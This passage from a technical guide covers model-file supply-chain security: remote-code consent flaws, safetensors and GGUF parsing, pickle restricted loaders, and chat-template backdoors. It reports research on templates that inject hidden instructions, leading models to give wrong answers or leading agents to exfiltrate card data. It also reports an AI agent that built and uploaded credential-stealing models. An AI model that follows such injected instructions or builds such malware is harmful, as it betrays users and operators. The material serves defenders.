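The scores are further apart for another flaw, which affects Transformers 5.2.0 when it loads LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The library let a `trust_remote_code` value in the repository's own configuration override the user's refusal, so the publisher could consent on the user's behalf. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) scores the flaw 7.7, assuming a complex attack that needs some privileges. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) scores it 9.6, assuming a simple attack that needs none. A company that urgently patches only Critical flaws would act on the second entry but not the first.

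In September the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about software flaws, described a milder failure in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), numbered VU#456290. Some repositories supply their own text-generation routine in a file called `custom_generate/generate.py`. Transformers copied this file into its local cache before checking for consent. If the user refused, the library didn't run the file but left it on the disk.

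Writing a file to disk is much less serious than running it, because a Python file does nothing until some program imports it. CERT/CC is concerned that a later load that the user does trust could pick up the attacker's file from a reused cache. In Kubernetes, the risk depends on where the cache is. A cache in the container's file system disappears with the container, but one on a persistent volume may serve many pods for months.

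| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVSS score | Effect without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusers, `None.py` (CVE-2026-44827) | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 | Runs code |
| Diffusers, timing (CVE-2026-45804) | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 7.5 | Runs code |
| Diffusers, local folders and second repositories (CVE-2026-44513) | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 | Runs code |
| Transformers, kernel field (CVE-2026-4372) | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with `kernels` | 5.3.0 | 7.8 | Runs code |
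| Transformers, `generate.py` (CVE-2026-80047) | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | No fix as of 1 September 2026 | None in CERT/CC's note | Writes a file |

Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), advisory ZDI-26-523, reports that a flaw in the timm library (PyTorch Image Models) let a malicious checkpoint, a file of saved weights, run code with the permissions of the program that opened it. The cause was unsafe deserialisation, as with pickle, so asking users to consent to custom code would not have prevented the attack. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.26.

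### Credential-stealing models from an AI agent

The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 relied on `auto_map` and the user's consent, not on a library flaw. Two pickle files also contained the same malicious code, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code.

According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, ARTEX, is an offensive security tool that ran on GPT-5.4 in this case. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

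The malicious code collected the settings and passwords in the container's environment, along with any Kubernetes service-account token, a credential that lets a pod give instructions to the cluster. It then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using an access token written into the code. A firewall that allows connections to Hugging Face for model downloads would normally allow this upload too. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from the hub but blocking their uploads to it.

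The agent became the first victim when it tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. The code published the agent's OpenAI key and database password. JFrog could read the agent's task list, which showed that it was also running a phishing server.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This repository had no weight files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code looked for storage volumes and database settings that seem to belong to a particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

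An attacker can also persuade a person to run malicious code directly, in which case `trust_remote_code` has no effect. In May 2026 a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the model card of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word. It included a script, `loader.py`, that installed credential-stealing malware on Windows computers when the user ran it. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository was among the most popular on the site at the time, with more than 200,000 downloads.

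### Refusing, reviewing and patching

The simplest control is to leave `trust_remote_code` off and record any exceptions. For the team with the 14 GB model, that means choosing a model whose architecture is already in Transformers, as most models' architectures are. This is harder for teams that want to use a new architecture in the weeks before the library supports it. Siddiq and colleagues found developers working around the restriction by editing model files or patching the library, but these private changes create their own maintenance and security problems.

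If the team needs a model with custom code, someone has to read that code as they would any other program from a stranger. The reviewer should start with the files named in `auto_map` and follow every import. Calls to `eval`, `exec` or `pickle.load`, system commands and further downloads all need an explanation. The reviewer should also search the configuration for `_target_` and `_attn_implementation_internal`, since these can cause code outside the repository's Python files to run.

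The review covers only the version the reviewer read, so the team must pin that revision or keep its own copy. The team can also move the approved Python files into the container image and register the model class with Transformers there. The server can then run with `trust_remote_code` off, and the code passes through the same checks as the rest of the company's software. Someone must still repeat the review when the publisher releases new code.

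Refusing or reviewing custom code does not help if the loading library ignores the setting, so the library needs regular updates. Updating only after a flaw is announced is too slow, because the fix may have been available for months. Hugging Face released the fix for the June Transformers flaw on 4 March, three months before Pluto Security published its findings, and the diffusers fix came out almost as long before Zaban and Shani's report. The known fixes require at least Transformers 5.3.0, diffusers 0.38.0, timm 1.0.26 and NeMo 2.3.2. Transformers 5.3.0 to 5.8.1 can still write an unapproved `generate.py` to disk, so CERT/CC advises users to inspect or clear the module cache periodically.

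On a cluster, the loading library is part of the serving container's image, so downloading the model again doesn't update the library. The team has to rebuild the image and restart the pods.

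## Formats that store only data, and what can still go wrong

A data-only format stores numbers and descriptions and has no instruction for calling code. To load one, a program reads a table of contents and copies bytes into memory. The two most common data-only formats for language models are safetensors, from Hugging Face, and GGUF, which appeared in August 2023. Both still need a parser that handles hostile files correctly, and neither makes the chat template safe.

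### The safetensors layout

According to the Safetensors documentation, a file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header as a whole number, with the least significant byte first. Next comes the header, written in JSON, a text notation for structured data. The rest of the file is the buffer, which contains the values of all the tensors, one after another.

For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets. The offsets mark where the tensor starts and ends, counted from the start of the buffer, not the start of the file. The header may also contain free text under the name `__metadata__`, where the vulnerable FlexTok library could read a function name supplied by an attacker.

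Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, the source code of the parser, includes a tiny test file with one 2-by-2 tensor of 32-bit integers. Its header is 60 bytes long:

```json
{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

Four numbers of four bytes each take up 16 bytes, so the tensor runs from offset 0 to offset 16. The numbers in the test file are all zero. With 1, 2, 3 and 4 in their place, the whole file would be 84 bytes long:

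| Bytes in the file | Offset in the buffer | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | | `3C 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Header length, 60 |
| 8–67 | | The JSON text above | Header |
| 68–71 | 0–3 | `01 00 00 00` | First row: 1 |
| 72–75 | 4–7 | `02 00 00 00` | First row: 2 |
| 76–79 | 8–11 | `03 00 00 00` | Second row: 3 |
| 80–83 | 12–15 | `04 00 00 00` | Second row: 4 |

The library's writer would add four spaces to the end of the header so that the buffer started at byte 72, a multiple of eight. In the team's 14 GB model, the header would take up tens of kilobytes and list a few hundred tensors, and the rest of the file would be weights.

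Safetensors files load quickly. A program can look up one tensor in the header and read only that part of the file. The research group EleutherAI, which helped pay for the audit, reports in its post *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that loading on a CPU is around 100 times faster than with other formats.

### What the parser checks

The parser makes these checks before it gives the program any tensor:

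| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The file has at least eight bytes, and the header fits inside the file | Reading past the end of the file |
| The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes | A header of unlimited size that uses up the memory |
| The header is valid text and valid JSON with the expected fields | Malformed headers that different programs would interpret differently |
| The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each of the others starts where the previous one ends | Gaps that could hide data, and tensors that share bytes |
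| The shape and number type multiply to a size that fits in a 64-bit integer | An enormous tensor that appears to be small |
| That size equals the distance between the two offsets | A shape that claims more or fewer numbers than the file contains |
| That size is a whole number of bytes | A tensor of 4-bit or 6-bit numbers that ends partway through a byte |
| The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file | Incomplete files, and extra data after the weights |

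The ban on shared bytes stops a small file from filling a server's memory. One of the library's tests gives ten tensors the same 16 bytes. If the parser accepted such a file, thousands of tensors could share one large block, and a program that copied each tensor would need thousands of times the file's size in memory.

The overflow check is necessary because a 64-bit integer wraps around to zero when it exceeds its maximum. Suppose a header describes a tensor of 2^62 + 4 four-byte numbers. The true size is 2^64 + 16 bytes, but the calculation wraps around and gives 16, which would match the offsets of the tiny file above.

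The parser doesn't enforce the documented rule that the header must begin with an opening brace. The developers left that check commented out with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, and it was still inactive in version 0.6.0 or later. A file with spaces before the brace therefore loads in Hugging Face's library but may fail in a stricter parser.

None of the checks examines the values of the weights, so a file full of "not a number" entries passes, as does a model with a backdoor.

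### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside review of the safetensors library in 2023. The security firm Trail of Bits assigned two engineers to it for five days. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) lists ten findings, three rated Medium and none High. The reviewers found no way to make a safetensors file run code.

Some of the checks in the table exist because of this audit. The earlier parser accepted extra data after the last tensor, so an attacker could build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program could load a harmless safetensors model from it while another loaded a malicious Keras model. The PDF of the audit report is also a polyglot and opens as a ZIP archive containing four sample files.

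Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. In the tenth, the parser accepts tensors that contain no numbers. The developers banned these at first but had to allow them again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

The auditors also recommended replacing JSON in the next version of the format, because JSON parsers handle unusual input differently. If a header lists the same tensor name twice, Python's built-in parser keeps the second entry, while a popular parser for the Go language keeps the first. A scanner and a server with different parsers could therefore read different weights from the same file. Hugging Face clarified the documentation but kept JSON.

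The audit is good evidence about the format's design but weaker evidence about today's code, because it covered one version of one library more than three years ago. The library has since moved to the PyTorch Foundation, and its maintainers hope this will help make a safe format the default everywhere.

### The GGUF layout

GGUF stores the configuration, tokenizer and chat template in the same file as the weights, whereas safetensors repositories keep them in separate files. GGUF's specification, *gguf.md*, comes from the developers of ggml, the software library used by the popular runtime llama.cpp.

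The header begins with the letters `GGUF`, followed by the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. Each metadata entry, such as the length of text the model can handle, has a name, a type and a value. The tensor table then gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and offset. The weights must start at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets a different alignment, so the program writing the file fills any gap before them with zeros.

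The same 2-by-2 tensor, with a single metadata entry to name the architecture, would produce this file (a working model needs more metadata):

| Bytes in the file | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | Header | `GGUF`, version 3, one tensor, one metadata entry |
| 24–68 | Metadata | `general.architecture` is `llama` |
| 69–112 | Tensor table | `test`, two dimensions of size 2, 32-bit integers, offset 0 |
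| 113–127 | Padding | 15 zero bytes |
| 128–143 | Weights | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The specification has no rule about bytes after the last tensor. Düzgün explains that runtimes read only the ranges the header points to, so someone could append an entire program at byte 144 and the model would load and behave as before. Safetensors rejects such a file because the declared tensors no longer fill it exactly.

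A team can apply the same rule to GGUF with a short script that works out where the last tensor ends, allows for padding, and rejects any file that continues beyond that point. Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar looks for these extra bytes and can write a clean copy with the same weights.

The stricter rule in safetensors doesn't prevent all hidden data. An attacker could declare an extra tensor that contains a program, and the parser would accept it. But the hidden bytes do nothing until some other program extracts and runs them.

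### Chat templates as programs

For every prompt, the chat template joins the conversation's messages in order into one text and marks who wrote each one. It also places the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, where the model has learned to give it priority. The template can do the same things whether the weights are stored as safetensors, GGUF or pickle.

A malicious template can execute code on the computer if the runtime doesn't restrict it. The library llama-cpp-python had this vulnerability (CVE-2024-34359) because it ran templates with access to Python's features. The developers fixed it in version 0.2.72 in 2024 by running templates in a sandbox, an environment that blocks dangerous operations.

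A sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding text to the prompt. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the templates of ordinary GGUF models. If the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase, the modified template put a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text as the original.

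The tests covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In one experiment the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Using the trigger with a clean template, or the altered template without the trigger, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to notice. For example, one model replied that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

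In another experiment, the hidden instruction told the models to include an attacker's web address. They did so in about 90% of answers when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when they had to encode it. Without the trigger, the address never appeared. Three of the models gave similar results in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, so switching between these runtimes offers no protection.

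The attack also worked on agents, which use a model to operate tools. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the altered template made two of three models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of runs. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19% of runs. The attack often failed on Qwen3-8B because the model ran out of space for its reasoning or kept working on the user's task. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials and then completed the purchase normally.

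Defences against prompt injection, in which hostile text arrives through a message or a web page, did little to help because the template adds its instruction to the system prompt, which those defences treat as trustworthy. One defence cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks.

These figures measure how reliably an altered template works once someone uses it, not how common such templates are. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same method of attack on models that classify text, in which a template can insert a hidden rule into the system prompt.

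### The November 2026 campaign

Düzgün found the Mir2k models in a scan that led to the first public report of altered chat templates combined with malware inside the model file. The scan analysed 572,184 templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

The Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models that people expected companies to release. The other two contained "uncensored" models that already carried the trojan but still had clean templates. The templates that replaced them on 26 November used a hidden system message to make the model print a command that read the trojan out of the model file on the user's disk.

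The actor hid the trojan differently in each file. In the first model, the actor put about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the second, the actor compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the files.

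A second account, timdedid, published the other three of the five malicious models, which were identical and contained no trojan. Their template checked for a phrase that begins many ordinary questions, then added a fake instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

The number of people infected is unknown and probably well below the 2,428 downloads. One person may download a file several times, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan but not the template that activates it. Loading the files did not run any code. The first attack worked only if a person copied the command, and the second only if an agent had permission to run programs.

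The team's Linux server couldn't have run the Windows trojan, and the command would have found no model file on a user's laptop. The second attack could still have reached employees because, although the server applies the template, a coding agent may run commands on the employee's computer.

Both Mir2k models would have passed a template review at upload, but a check for trailing bytes would have caught them on the first day. A team should therefore run both checks and repeat them for every new version.

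Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template line by line with the original publisher's version. This is particularly useful for GGUF because volunteers make many of the files by compressing other people's models. Companies also change templates for good reasons, so a difference only means that someone needs to read the new lines. The work is manageable because most models share their templates. In April 2026, the researchers counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates. ThreatRoundup suggests giving the runtime a separate, reviewed template file to use instead of the one in the model.

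### Flaws in the parsers

Loading a data-only file can still run an attacker's code if the parser has a memory-safety flaw. The parser reads lengths and counts that an attacker may have chosen. In C and C++, a program that uses a false count without checking it can write past the memory it reserved and overwrite other data, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. An early 2024 version of llama.cpp had such a flaw in the code that reads the number of tensors in a GGUF file (CVE-2024-21836).

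A later version of the C++ reader, shown on Searchfox (a site for browsing source code), contains explicit checks, including one that stops the program if a requested metadata value lies beyond the data it has read. Programmers have to write each check themselves, and omitting even one may leave a vulnerability.

Hugging Face wrote the safetensors parser in Rust, a language that adds most of these checks automatically, so a mistake usually stops the program before it can overwrite memory. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the core library used none of Rust's "unsafe" features, which switch off some of the protections, and that the part connecting it to Python used only a few.

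Files that store only data can still cause crashes and delays. *Vulnerability Report*, a bug report posted on Hugging Face, warns that a header with 100,000 or more tensors can overload a server. The parser's 100 MB limit leaves room for over a million short entries, and the parser accepts empty tensors, so such a file needs no weights. The report is one person's account, but a memory limit on the container is easy to set and keeps the problem from spreading to other programs on the same machine. The pod may still restart, load the same file and fail again until someone replaces the model.

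The practical defence is to keep the runtime updated and limit its permissions. A team that serves GGUF files should treat each new release of llama.cpp as a security update, because only the parser's checks prevent a hostile file from corrupting the server's memory.

### Converting a pickle model

Many popular repositories still contain pickle files, and a team may want a model that is available only in that format. Converting it to safetensors normally means loading the pickle file, copying out the tensors and saving them in the new format. Any malicious code in the pickle file runs when it is loaded for conversion.

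Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded PyTorch files without restrictions, so a malicious file could run code during conversion. The script's documentation was correct that the converted file couldn't contain code, but it had no warning about the conversion itself. The developers added a warning and a confirmation step. HiddenLayer studied the same risk in Hugging Face's online conversion service, where an attacker could use a malicious model to take over the converter and propose altered files to other repositories in the service's name.

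The team should therefore convert the model on a temporary machine with no credentials, no network connection and no access to shared storage. A restricted loader adds protection if the file works with one. For the 14 GB model, the machine needs about 28 GB of disk space for two copies, and usually enough memory for one. Afterwards the team copies out only the safetensors file and deletes the machine.

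Isolation protects the team's other systems but not the converted weights. Code in the pickle file could change the weights in memory as they load, and the converter would then save the changed weights in a valid safetensors file. A backdoor already in the weights would also survive conversion. The team should test the converted model as it would any new one.

The team must then delete the old pickle file from its copy of the repository because, as *PickleBall* notes, the file remains a risk after conversion. A program that can't find or read the new file may load the old one instead, and a colleague may load it by mistake. The server's settings should also require safetensors, so that a missing file causes an error.

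Some models don't convert cleanly to safetensors. Snyk's *vulnerabilities in deep learning file formats* notes that the format cannot store custom neural network layers. If a pickle file contains a complete Python object, the team can save its weights but must get the model's code from elsewhere and review it. A scikit-learn model may consist of decision trees and data-preparation steps that don't fit into a plain list of tensors, so it needs a different format or has to stay in pickle.

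Shared weights are a smaller problem. Some language models use the same tensor at the input and the output, but safetensors doesn't allow two names for the same bytes. The converter has to store the tensor twice, or store it once and rely on the loading library to use it in both places.

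## Loaders that allow only approved functions

A team that can't convert a pickle model to a data-only format can still limit what the file does while it loads. A restricted loader reads an ordinary pickle file but lets it use only the callables on an allowlist. It blocks dangerous callables that a blocklist might miss, but it also blocks harmless ones that some models need.

### Checking names before importing them

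Python's unpickler looks up every name that a file imports with a method called `find_class`, which a programmer can replace. The version below approves only Python's ordered dictionary:

```python
import pickle

ALLOWED = {("collections", "OrderedDict")}

class RestrictedUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) not in ALLOWED:
            raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} is not allowed")
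        return super().find_class(module, name)
```

Suppose a program uses this class to load the 30-byte file that prints `hello`. At byte 19, the `STACK_GLOBAL` opcode looks up `print` in the module `builtins`. That pair isn't on the list, so the loader stops with an error before the call at byte 28.

The loader has to check a function's whole name against the approved list, because a name that starts with a trusted library's name can still lead to a dangerous function, as in the NeMo case.

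A stricter loader also checks the steps that call functions or restore an object's state. A model file may need to import a class just to create an empty object, and the loader can permit that without letting the file call everything it imports.

### PyTorch's weights-only unpickler

PyTorch has a restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, which a program selects by calling `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`. mikaylagawarecki explains in *BC-Breaking Change* that PyTorch's developers rewrote the pickle machine for this loader. A file can't import modules, so it can't trigger the code that Python runs during an import. It can use only approved classes and functions that the program has already loaded.

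The description of PyTorch's code change *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* gives the original list. The list covers Python's basic values and containers, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's types for tensors and their storage. These are enough to load a state dict, a dictionary that pairs the name of each tensor in a model with its values. If the publisher of the team's 14 GB model saved it as a plain state dict, the file should load without additions to the list.

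Some publishers save the whole model object instead, and the default list doesn't cover those files. For old files of this kind, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends `weights_only=False`, which restores the ordinary unpickler and lets the file call any function. That advice is reasonable for files from a team's own old training runs but not for a stranger's model.

The option was added in PyTorch 1.13 in late 2022 and was off by default. Version 2.4 began warning users that this would change. PyTorch turned the option on by default in nightly test builds in November 2024 and in version 2.6, released in January 2025. The release announcement describes the new default as an important security improvement that breaks compatibility with some older code. As an example of the danger, mikaylagawarecki cites a ByteDance intern who attacked the company's training runs, partly by putting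 malicious code into saved models. Those files came from inside the company, so a rule that trusted internal models would not have helped.

The `torch.load` default applies only when the calling program doesn't set `weights_only` or supply its own pickle module. It doesn't affect files opened with joblib, dill or Python's own `pickle.load`. A team that can't edit every call to `torch.load` can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which overrides even an explicit `weights_only=False`. In Kubernetes, the team can set the variable in the pod's specification.

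Another variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, turns the protection off wherever the program doesn't set `weights_only` itself. A container image from another company could set this variable, so the team should check the image's environment variables as well as its PyTorch version.

### Adding a function to the list

When the unpickler finds a name that isn't on the list, it stops and prints the name in an error message. The user can approve the name for the rest of the program with `add_safe_globals`, or for a single block of code with `safe_globals`:

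```python
import torch
from audio_library import Scaler

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([Scaler]):
    model = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
```

The narrower form is safer on a server that loads several models, because the approval doesn't apply to the next file. A user can also call `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` to list the unapproved names without loading the file. This list may be incomplete because a file can create some types, such as NumPy's number types, while it loads. These types may cause another error after the user has approved everything on the list.

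Each addition to the approved list is a security decision because the model file supplies the arguments. A malicious file can call any approved function with any values it can construct, and it can create an object of any approved class and set its state. For example, a function that reads a file from disk may be harmless with the path in a legitimate model but dangerous with a path to the server's credentials.

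Before approving a function, a reviewer has to read its code and consider the worst arguments it could receive. For a class, the reviewer should also read the `__new__` and `__setstate__` methods, if it has them. The approval covers only a name, and a library update can change the code behind that name, so the team has to review the code again after an update.

Adding a NumPy number type to the approved list is usually low-risk, but adding Python's `getattr` is much riskier because it fetches any attribute of an object by name. If a loader checks only imports, a file could use `getattr` to reach a function that nobody approved and then call it. The weights-only unpickler makes this harder by also checking calls.

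PyTorch's error message is a weak point in this process. The first fix listed is to set `weights_only=False`, with a note that this will likely work but should be done only if the file comes from a trusted source. An engineer with a broken deployment may well choose this fix because it takes a one-word change and no review.

### How many models the default list refuses

*PickleBall* measured how often the default list blocks model files in popular repositories. The researchers took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories with models only in pickle format and extracted the names of the callables in each file without loading it. They could examine 1,426 of the repositories. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one file used a callable that the weights-only unpickler refuses. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

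The files used only 36 different unapproved callables. A few from NumPy and Transformers accounted for most of the cases, and the others came from smaller libraries.

The 15.4% figure probably overstates how many models are unusable with the restricted loader. A repository counted as failing if any of its files failed, even one that didn't contain the weights. *PickleBall* reports that people who fine-tune language models often publish an extra pickle file with their training settings. A server doesn't need that file, so refusing it would do no harm.

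However, PyTorch's default list blocks every model from some libraries. One is Flair, a Python library for analysing text. Its model `ner-english-fast`, which finds names of people and places, has been downloaded more than a million times. Flair's models contain objects from its own classes, which aren't on PyTorch's list, so the maintainers turned off the weights-only unpickler inside Flair's loading function.

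Anyone who loads a model the way flair's documentation recommends therefore gets the unrestricted unpickler, whatever the PyTorch version, and never sees an error or a request for consent. Forcing the protection back on with the environment variable would stop the model from loading. To confirm that this model was harmless, the *PickleBall* researchers reviewed its operations by hand and then read flair's source code, which few users would do for each model.

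A team can at least check whether a library does this by running the code checker Bandit on the library's source code as well as its own. Bandit's rule *B614* detects unsafe calls to `torch.load`.

### A separate list for each library

PickleBall, the loader the paper introduces, replaces the fixed list with one made for the class of model the user expects. A benign file should need only the callables that rebuild an object of that class, and the library's source code contains most of the information needed to identify them. PickleBall uses static analysis, which examines this code without running it.

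The analysis starts with the model's class and keeps a queue of classes to examine. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall finds the function the method returns, adds it to the lists of permitted imports and permitted calls, and queues the types of the function's arguments. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class to the import list only and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes. Each class enters the queue once, so the process always ends.

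The paper illustrates this with a small library in which a `Model` contains a `Tensor`, and a function reads the tensor's weights from disk:

| Class examined | What the analysis finds | Added to the import list | Added to the call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No `__reduce__` method, and one attribute of type `Tensor` | `Model` | Nothing |
| `Tensor` | A `__reduce__` method that returns `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` |

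A file that names `os.system` would fail under this policy because rebuilding a `Model` never requires it.

In real libraries, the two lists differ greatly in length. For flair, PickleBall permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. The flair models in the test used 34 imports and 6 calls. The import list is long because the analysis often can't tell which type an attribute will have, so it includes every candidate. The short call list limits the damage from these unnecessary entries.

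The analysis can also miss a callable that a benign model needs, because Python lets a program add attributes to an object at any time. PickleBall therefore continues loading when it meets an unapproved import, but replaces the callable with a stub object that records the missing name and raises a security error if anything tries to use it. For example, 12 flair models contained training details that the analysis had missed, but they loaded and worked normally because nothing used those details afterwards.

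PickleBall also blocks some ways of bypassing the lists. It prevents a file from changing an imported object's internal name to match an approved one, and it rejects the opcodes that fetch functions by number, which Qin and colleagues used in their attack on Python's lookup table.

### PickleBall's results

The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 benign models from 16 libraries. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two. They counted a benign model as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output for a test input as it did when loaded with the ordinary unpickler.

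PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for the weights-only unpickler with its default list. Both loaders stopped all 84 malicious files. The benign results varied sharply by library:

| Library | Purpose | Models | Loaded by the weights-only unpickler | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | Text analysis | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | Audio processing | 14 | 0 | 10 |
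| YOLOv5 | Finding objects in images | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | Finding objects in images | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | Speech synthesis | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | Various | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on which models were sampled. The weights-only unpickler failed on every model from four libraries and loaded every model from the other twelve. With fewer YOLO models in the sample, both loaders would have scored much higher. The average doesn't describe any library well, so a team will learn more from its own library's results in the table.

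YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. *PickleBall* attributes these to inconsistent names. For example, the analysis approved `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but the files called the same class `models.common.Conv`. Another reason, according to Qin and colleagues, is that these models rely on customised or potentially harmful callables, including `getattr`. Treating the two names as equivalent could fix a naming problem, but loading a model that needs `getattr` means approving a function that an attacker would also want.

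The two MeloTTS models failed later than the others. They loaded, but the library then opened a second pickle file while producing speech, and PickleBall blocked a call in that file. Stub objects can also cause late failures, since the error appears only when something uses the stub. A team using PickleBall should therefore send realistic test requests to a model before putting it into service. The researchers tested the models that contained stubs this way, using larger test datasets, and none of those models failed.

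PickleBall's checks added 2.62% to loading time on average, and the median increase was 0.42 milliseconds. Loading was timed with and without the checks using the Python version of pickle. A program that normally uses the faster C version would slow down more, but the pickle part of a large model is so small that the delay should rarely matter. Generating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library and is necessary only when the library changes.

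PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files in the test is limited evidence of its security, because none of the 82 files from Hugging Face was designed to defeat it using the functions it permits. Their creators expected an unrestricted unpickler, so they called obviously dangerous functions such as `eval` and `system`.

PickleBall also requires the user to know which class the file is supposed to contain and to trust the library that defines it. Its analysis can't examine classes written in C, so for PyTorch's own components it uses the weights-only unpickler's list. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the analysis would work, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each. PickleBall is promising for libraries such as flair, where the current alternative is no restriction, but a team would need a programmer to adopt it.

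### Misusing approved functions

An allowlist controls which functions a file can call but not what it uses them for. A hostile file could combine several approved functions, or give one of them unexpected arguments, to do something the library's programmers never intended. Attackers have long used this method against other kinds of software, assembling attacks from pieces of code already in the program.

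*PickleBall* reports no known such attack on its loader. It also cites *Pain Pickle* (2022), in which Nan-Jung Huang and colleagues developed ways to bypass handwritten restricted unpicklers. When an unpickler blocked repeated attribute lookups and indexing, as PickleBall and the weights-only unpickler do, their method could no longer find attacks automatically, and a person had to study the list of approved functions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the approved functions are safe together. A longer list gives an attacker more functions to combine, which is another reason to add as few as possible.

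A file can also do harm without calling any suspicious function. PyTorch warns that the weights-only unpickler doesn't prevent denial of service, for example by a file that uses up the server's memory. Loading can also produce an object that looks normal but corrupts memory when the program uses it later. PyTorch's example is a set of tensors whose index values point outside the memory reserved for the data.

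### Flaws in the weights-only unpickler

Two flaws have allowed attacks even when the program set `weights_only=True`. Ji'an Zhou found both of them.

The flaw CVE-2025-32434, made public in April 2025, let a malicious file run commands on the machine that loaded it, even with PyTorch's `weights_only=True` option on. According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, PyTorch's documentation had until then described the option as safe. The affected files bypassed the list of approved functions because `torch.load` passed them to PyTorch's separate TorchScript loader. The fix stops `torch.load` from doing this when the option is on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed.

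This flaw also affected vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Its developers had tried to fix an earlier vulnerability by adding `weights_only=True` to their calls to `torch.load`, but the fix didn't work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, according to Corgea's copy of the advisory for CVE-2025-24357. A team therefore has to check the versions of both vLLM and PyTorch.

In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added the warnings about denial of service and memory corruption to the documentation. The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, followed in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026) lists all versions before 2.10.0 as affected. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), which rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, the unpickler didn't properly check some opcodes or the declared sizes of stored data. A malicious file could cause the memory corruption the developers had warned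 about, and possibly run code, without importing any unapproved function.

Updating through an operating system's own packages may not be enough. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable, although 2.6.0 had fixed the earlier flaw. A container image that installs PyTorch from these packages would need a newer copy from another source.

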